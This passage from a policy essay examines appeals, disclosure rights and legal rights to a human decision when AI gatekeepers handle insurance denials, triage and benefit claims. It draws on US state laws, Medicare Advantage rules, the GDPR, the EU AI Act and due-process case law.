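Future systems may pursue every available appeal. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle healthcare paperwork, simulates both the clinic and the insurer. The clinic's case ends only when the insurer issues an authorization number or no appeals remain. If clinics' agents appealed every denial in Medicare Advantage, appeals would rise almost ninefold, and insurers and independent reviewers would have to hire many more people or automate their own decisions.

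The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) cites an estimate that providers spent $25.7 billion on adjudicating claims in 2023, money that could otherwise have gone to care. Jeff Levin-Scherz of Harvard's school of public health warned in a Becker's report that making requests easier can also help people who ask for unnecessary treatment.

In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva encourages patients to try the new tools but says she would prefer a system with fewer illegal denials. Claimable's founder, Bokhari, replied in the WABE report that insurers were using AI against patients to begin with.

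A patient who needs treatment now can't wait for a better system, and an AI-written appeal letter may be the only help she can afford. But if a payer and a clinic agreed in advance on what evidence a request needs, they could avoid many denials without having to out-argue each other. Stanford HAI notes that some vendors already sell shared tools meant to do this.

### When there is no decision to appeal

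The woman with the broken hip can appeal because her insurer made a formal decision. When a triage bot sends a man with chest pain to a pharmacy, it has recommended a service rather than refused one, and the GP practice may record his request as complete. He gets no notice or deadline and has no reviewer to send his case to. Even in prior authorization, some requests end without a decision on the merits, and KFF's totals exclude those that clinics withdrew or insurers dismissed. WISeR at least issues a letter with each advance refusal, although patients can't appeal the refusal.

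Medicare Advantage is a useful model because members have a right to ask, orally or in writing, for a formal decision on coverage, called an organization determination. A triage service could similarly let a patient who has been redirected ask for a formal decision. He would press a button or tell the receptionist that he disagreed. A clinician would then read his original words, call him, and record a reason if she still thought he didn't need an appointment.

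The practice would have to respond to an appeal within hours, since a 30-day appeal is useless to someone with chest pain. This needn't take much staff time. If a practice redirects 60 people a day and one in ten objects, six five-minute calls would take half an hour. But patients who trust the bot's mistake won't object, so the practice would still have to follow up a random sample of those who don't object.

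### Making appeals easier to win

In Medicare Advantage, the patient has to start the first appeal herself, but if the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes to independent review automatically. Congress could send every denial to an independent reviewer automatically. If 95% of wrongful denials were then reversed, the payer's saving in the nursing-facility example would fall to $600, before counting the cost of the extra reviews. At an assumed $200 each, 4.1 million reviews would cost $820 million a year.

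A sensible place to begin would be skilled nursing facilities, where patients are frail and 95% of appeals succeed. The first cases could be requests for people who already live in nursing homes. Insurers denied 40% of these in June 2024, compared with 11% of requests for everyone else.

A deadline could protect people whose requests go unanswered. If a Medicare Advantage insurer takes too long over an appeal, the case moves to the independent reviewer, according to Medicare Interactive, a consumer guide. A stricter rule would count the request as approved. That would give payers a strong reason to answer on time, but they could refuse everything still open on the last day or ask for one more document to pause the deadline. The rule would need to limit such requests and require a reason specific to the patient. For risky procedures, a missed deadline should probably trigger an urgent review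 by a clinician instead of automatic approval.

Patients who are already receiving care could keep it while they appeal. Gene Lokken's family paid for his care themselves, but a family without savings might have had to take him home. If a day in a nursing facility costs $500, continuing care through a six-day appeal costs the insurer $3,000. The insurer would have owed that money anyway if the patient wins, so the only added cost is care for patients who lose. That averages $150 per appeal if 95% of appeals succeed, and about $1,700 if 43% do.

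The insurer should bear that cost unless the patient has acted dishonestly. If she risked a $3,000 bill for losing, she might leave the facility even with a strong case. Some people would appeal just to stay a few days longer, so the reviewer would need to decide quickly. A patient still in hospital waiting for a place has no existing service to continue, so the speed of the decision matters most to her.

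## Legal rights to a human decision

A claimant may want protection before there is a decision to appeal. She may want to know that software is processing her file, or to have a person decide her case in the first place. Depending on where she lives and who pays for the service, she may be entitled to notice that AI is in use, a human decision, an explanation, a hearing or contact with a human. The law treats these as separate rights, and having one often doesn't give her the others.

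### Notice that AI is in use

Chatbots in the European Union have had to be identified as AI since August 2026, when the AI Act's transparency rules took effect, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The requirement covers a triage bot, unless it is obvious to patients that it is a machine, but not software that scores benefit applications in the background, because applicants never interact with it. From December 2027, organisations will also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several countries had yet to appoint theirs.

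US states differ on whether health insurers must disclose their use of AI. Indiana insurers must disclose when they use AI to deny a prior-authorization request, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Georgia's new law does not require disclosure to patients or providers.

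A patient can learn whether software affected her own case from a notice in the refusal letter, but not from a handbook sentence saying that the insurer "may use AI". With a notice on each denial, the patients who sued Cigna would have known whether PxDx had handled their bills. Three of them couldn't show that it had.

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to send a patient clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human, unless a clinician has reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover administrative messages about appointments and bills, and a gatekeeper may send many of those.

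### A human decision in US health insurance

Medicare Advantage has the clearest federal rule. An insurer must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In 2024, CMS explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end coverage because of that prediction alone. The Lokken plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth ended coverage this way.

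CMS enforces the rule through audits and penalties. Patients generally can't sue under it, so they have to appeal or, as in the Lokken case, rely on promises in their insurance documents. The rule sets no minimum for what a reviewer must read. KFF notes that federal rules for Medicaid managed care require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial, but don't mention AI.

California's SB 1120, also in force since January 2025, goes further. It covers any AI, algorithm or other software tool that an insurer uses to review medical necessity, so an insurer can't avoid the law by switching to fixed rules. The tool must consider the patient's individual circumstances and can't rely solely on data about groups. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically, and state regulators can inspect it. Above all, the tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of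 medical necessity, a decision that only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make.

The word "delay" could matter a great deal, but the statute doesn't settle whether software delays a request by leaving it in a queue for a week while approving others in seconds. Arguably it does. An insurer would answer that the shortage of reviewers caused the delay, and that the patients in the queue would have waited anyway.

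Many later laws bar insurers from relying on AI as the sole basis for denying care, a principle the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) identifies in the 2026 statutes, but the laws' wording differs. Suppose software drafts a refusal of a spinal injection because it missed the note about physiotherapy, and a doctor signs after reading only the software's summary. The last column of the table shows how each law most naturally applies to this case, though a court could disagree.

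| State | What the law forbids | Is the doctor's signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, Iowa | AI as the sole basis for a denial or delay | Unclear, since the summary also came from the AI |
| Georgia | A denial by AI before a clinical peer's review | Depends on whether reading a summary counts as a review |
| California | Software denying, delaying or modifying care | Unclear, since a doctor formally decided |
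| Arizona | A denial without a medical director's independent judgment | Probably not |
| Texas | An automated system making a denial "wholly or partly" | Probably not |

Arizona's law began as a bill about AI, but the AMA, the largest association of US doctors, reports that the final version doesn't single out AI. It requires the medical director to review each denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This wording has the advantage of also covering a doctor who would sign whatever a nurse or a simple code-matching program recommends. Requiring a human for denials also predates current AI systems. According to the *State AI Health Tracker*, Arkansas passed a law in 2017 that lets other qualified staff approve requests but allows only a physician to deny them.

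Some states add rules that could help outsiders check compliance. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, requires annual reports on AI-assisted denials, and Utah's will require insurers to publish their approval and denial figures from January 2027, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Maryland lets the state inspect and audit the tools, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). In Iowa, qualified reviewers must also take part in consultations and appeals, the National Law Review reports, so an insurer can't rely on software alone after the first stage.

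Two gaps affect many patients. Almost all of these laws concern medical necessity, as KFF points out, so they don't necessarily cover a refusal on administrative grounds. For example, an insurer might be able to let software refuse a request because the plan excludes the treatment. The second gap is that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, exempts employers from most state insurance law if they pay for their workers' care themselves. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans funded this way. Their main protection is ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review, and the government hasn't explained what that means for AI.

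The requirement still has some force. The US Department of Labor sued a large company that administers such plans, alleging that it denied claims automatically and in bulk without judging medical need for each claim. The company settled and set up a fund for the affected patients. The case may not have involved AI, which suggests that regulators can challenge some automated denials without a new law.

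### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law overriding state AI rules, so the state protections remain in force. The main federal challenge is a December 2025 executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed that states with "onerous" ones lose access to certain broadband funds.

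The order also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The last exception would probably protect the rules a state sets for its own benefits offices. There is no exception for health insurance, and the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that the order could push states towards weaker laws that insurers can evade more easily.

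That could happen, because a legislature may give up on a bill to avoid a lawsuit. But the order singles out laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Requiring a doctor to decide on denials does neither, though requiring disclosure of AI use comes closer. The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 also protects state insurance laws, generally preventing a federal statute from displacing them unless the statute specifically relates to insurance.

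In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws that conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, disputes the agency's power to do this. Colorado's AI law was a prominent target, but the state had replaced it in May with a version based mainly on notice, before any court ruled on the suits against the original.

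The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The leading bill now is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a standard for catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would limit new state duties on AI developers but preserve rules for those who deploy AI. An insurer that buys a tool is a deployer, so SB 1120 should still apply to it. An insurer that builds its own tool might argue that it is also a developer.

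### A human decision in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two, the organisation must offer human intervention and let the person state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but these need not be the same ones. Decisions based on health data generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

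The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a human signs every decision, the organisation can say that Article 22 doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only a general description and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

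The same reasoning could apply to an AI gatekeeper. If a vendor scores applications and caseworkers follow the score in 98 of 100 cases, the vendor may legally be making the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. This would be much harder to argue if caseworkers departed from the score in 40 of 100 cases. The court gave no percentage, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that the court was ruling on credit scoring. But a claimant's lawyer would have good reason to ask how often caseworkers override the score.

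Claimants can complain to a data-protection authority, which can impose fines, or go to court themselves. The rules may still change, because the European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a broader package. DLA Piper reports that legislators were still considering the data-protection part separately when the AI part passed in June 2026.

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose replacement rules have been in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, including health data. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement",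 so a reviewer who signs without reading should not count. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

These rules could affect Smart Triage, which can allocate GP appointments without staff involvement. It uses health data, so the practice needs one of the narrower legal grounds if the system's decisions are significant. Offering an appointment on Wednesday instead of Tuesday is probably not significant, but keeping someone with chest pain from seeing a doctor probably is. For benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make decisions for which an official is responsible.

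### An explanation

Anyone subject to a decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that against her rights.

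A useful answer for a benefit applicant might be: "You scored 11 because you can wash and dress without help. If you had needed help with washing, you would have scored 10." She can check whether that is true. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that the court's Advocate General, in an opinion on the SCHUFA case, wanted explanations to cover the general weight of each factor and the reasons for the particular result. The paper objects that an account of the algorithm can neglect the social context of the decision. An applicant could fully understand why she scored 11 and still have no reason to think the scale is fair.

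Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. It applies to decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

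The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care. It also covers systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The list leaves some gatekeepers out. For private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing but not decisions on claims. A GP's booking tool might not count as "emergency" triage, even if some of its users have emergencies. Software that only prepares a file for a caseworker may also fall outside the list, unless it profiles the applicant.

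The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most general provisions, including notice from chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for public benefits and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
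| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation behind the postponement didn't amend Article 86, so formally the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who invoked it today might be told that no system qualifies yet. Even after December 2027, the Act won't cover systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2030. An agency that installs a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply.

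### A hearing

In the US, the Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process, and the Supreme Court has treated benefits that people are legally entitled to as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Recipients had the right to be told the reasons, speak in person, question witnesses and have an impartial person decide based on the evidence from the hearing. The court thought written submissions were inadequate because many recipients couldn't write effectively. The same concern applies to people who can't explain themselves on an online form.

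Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, since he could have one afterwards. It set out three factors that courts still weigh:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

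Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas lost 24 hours of home care a week after the state began using an algorithm. If the state's software had blocked their renewal and she had asked for a hearing before the cut, the first factor would strongly favour her, because winning later wouldn't give her back the months without help to get out of bed. The second would also favour her if a hearing could expose an error such as the software's mishandling of cerebral palsy. The state would point to the cost of hearings and of the care it provided before a decision, which it might never recover.

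Some rough numbers show how the factors interact, although courts don't calculate this way. If a hearing costs $1,000 and reduces the chance of a wrongful cut from 20% to 5%, it is worth holding when:

**0.15 × harm from a wrongful cut > $1,000**

The harm therefore has to exceed about $6,700 to justify a hearing. At $20 an hour, Dobbs would lose care worth that much in 14 weeks, even without counting bedsores or falls. The value of a hearing depends heavily on the explanation that comes before it. If Dobbs couldn't see how the software had calculated her hours, a hearing might reduce the error rate by only two percentage points, and the harm would have to exceed $50,000.

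In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho reached a similar conclusion about Medicaid budgets for disabled people. It held that the state's formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, and that they needed better notice and a real chance to challenge the result. The court examined how the state had built the formula as well as how it treated individual objections.

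Due process leaves large gaps in protection for people whose claims go through an AI gatekeeper. It binds governments but usually not private companies. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that private insurers weren't acting for the state when they withheld payment while reviewing whether treatment was necessary. It added that injured workers had no property right to payment until they had shown that the treatment was reasonable and necessary. A patient who needs prior authorization is in a similar position, because it hasn't yet been decided whether she qualifies.

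WISeR might be easier to challenge, since its vendors act for a federal agency. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let employees of private insurance carriers decide Medicare disputes, partly because the carriers had no financial interest in the outcome, but WISeR's vendors do have a financial interest. CMS could reply that someone neutral hears appeals of denied claims, though patients can't appeal a refusal to approve care in advance.

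Neither *Goldberg* nor *Mathews* says that a human must make the first decision, because no party raised the question. *Goldberg* requires an impartial decision-maker, and an agency could argue that software is more impartial than its staff. The agency would have a harder time arguing that a claimant has had a hearing if nothing she said could change the result.

### Contact with a human

Laws on access to a human representative mostly protect customers. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 lets people ask to speak to a human, stops companies from relying on automated systems alone, and sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have a year to adapt. The law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications. A large private health insurer may be covered, subject to separate rules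 for the insurance industry. The law's list of basic services doesn't include public health care or benefits offices, even though people often can't switch to another provider for these services.

Besides California's coming right to a human agent, a proposed federal law, the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a human in the US on request. The bill is aimed at businesses, so it could help someone calling an insurer but not someone calling the Social Security Administration.

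A right to be transferred to a person can also leave callers waiting in a queue. If 600 callers a day ask an insurer's bot for a person and staff can take only 400 calls, the insurer can transfer all 600 at once and still leave 200 without help. Spain's time limit addresses this better than a right merely to ask for a person, but a law for benefits offices would also need to guarantee that the person who answers can change the record or restart a payment.

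### Does the decision-maker have to be human?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Humans can also be biased and inscrutable, and an institution can test software on thousands of cases in a way it can't test a caseworker. He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. If a caseworker takes two months and refuses 15 of every 100 eligible applicants, while software takes one night and refuses 10, requiring the caseworker means five more wrongful refusals and a longer wait for everyone.

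One reply is that claimants can't check those numbers. Dobbs could find out whether a nurse had visited her, but not how often the algorithm was wrong. A rule that a doctor must sign is much easier to enforce than a rule that decisions must be accurate. But insurers can then aim for the signature instead of an accurate decision, and they can supply a signature in 1.2 seconds. A right to an accurate decision would have the right aim but would be hard to enforce until regulators required independent audits and published the results. SB 1120 makes insurers review their tools' performance, but patients would learn much more from an error rate.

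In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a different argument for human judges. They hold that people who judge others should be open to judgment in turn, because this is part of what makes judgment legitimate in a democracy. The argument has some force when an official decides whether to believe an asylum seeker's account of torture, but much less when a pharmacist checks whether a prescription matches a list. Few patients would refuse an instant approval just because no one had taken moral responsibility for it.

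Contestability is a more practical aim, but it requires more than a form for objections. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that explanations alone don't make decisions contestable, and mentions predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about the same person. If four of ten such models would approve an applicant who was refused, she has a good argument that the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model. To make that argument, she needs access to the other models' results and a reviewer with the authority to act on them.

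The two positions come closer together here. A right to contest the decision does little for Margaret, the hypothetical applicant with dementia, unless someone can depart from the formula when it doesn't fit. German administrative law makes a similar distinction, allowing an authority to fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or evaluative judgment.

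Applied to gatekeepers, that principle would let software approve a request that plainly meets the criteria, and perhaps reject a duplicate, but a person would decide whether Margaret can safely live alone. A legislature could get around the principle by removing the discretion first, which would make a right to a human decision of little use to Margaret. Australia removed discretion of this kind when it took away assessors' power to adjust funding levels.
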